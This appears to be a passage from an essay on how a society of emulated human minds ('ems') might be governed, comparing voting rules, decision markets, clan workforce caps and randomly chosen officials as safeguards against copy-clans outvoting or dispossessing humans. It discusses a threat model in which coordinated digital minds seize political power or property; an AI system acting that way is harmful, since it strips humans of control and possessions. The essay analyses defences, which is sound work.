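| Voting rule | Humans' share of the votes | Does a clan gain votes by copying? |
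|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 1% | Yes |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 0.001% | Only if it rents more hardware |
| One vote per human and one per clan | 99.99999% | No |
| Separate majorities of humans and of ems | A veto | Only among ems |

Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. One em running at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as 1,000 copies running at human speed and would cost about as much to run, so a clan would gain no votes by splitting its hardware among more copies. But votes would depend on spending on hardware, and humans would have almost no votes.

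Under the third rule, humans could outvote every em in the world. Shulman and Bostrom come close to this rule when they suggest that a person who makes duplicates might have to share her vote with them. A reader of *Superintelligence 18* proposed giving each family of copies one vote, a basic income and shared responsibility for crimes. Others asked what would happen to copies who had changed and wanted to leave, or whose own family abused them. The reader suggested limiting how many could leave each year, depending on how fast the economy grew. Without a limit, a clan could gain votes by sending members away. But the limit might force a specialist who had spent ten years away from her copies to wait a long time for a vote of her own.

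Requiring separate majorities of humans and ems seems fairer than giving a trillion ems 1,000 votes between them. Weighted votes are already common where equal votes would be unsuitable, as Plurality notes of companies and the European Union. Requiring both majorities for changes to property law would stop a coalition of clans from taxing humans out of their homes. But it would also let human investors block reform of the contracts that copies inherit, so courts would need the power to cancel unfair contracts without a vote.

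Hanson suggests that some cities might instead govern by decision markets, where people bet on which policy would best serve an agreed goal. Clans could not win there by copying voters. But if the goal were the city's profit, bettors might back a policy of evicting humans who use valuable land.

A limit on each clan's share of the workforce would help more against high fees than against political coalitions. A limit of 10% would raise the number of clans needed for a majority from 24 to 27, if the other clans took up the lost work in proportion to their size. A limit of 1% would raise the number to 88, but employers would have to turn away many of the best workers.

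Working in teams with members of other clans could weaken an em's loyalty to its own. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, and many teams to socialize mostly among themselves. A lawyer might then care more about the accountant and the engineer on her team than about copies of herself she has never met. That could divide the clans, but a team made up only of ems would have no particular reason to protect humans.

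Mixed teams would be more useful in the police and the property registers. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups to jointly supervise any autonomous security force. Suppose that seizing a human's property required the approval of ten officials picked at random from the whole em workforce. If half of all ems supported the seizure and the officials decided independently, the chance that all ten would approve would be about 1 in 1,000. The protection would be much weaker if a clan could choose the officials or order its members how to decide. Humans would do best to establish such rules while they still own most of the hardware, since they will have less to bargain with later.
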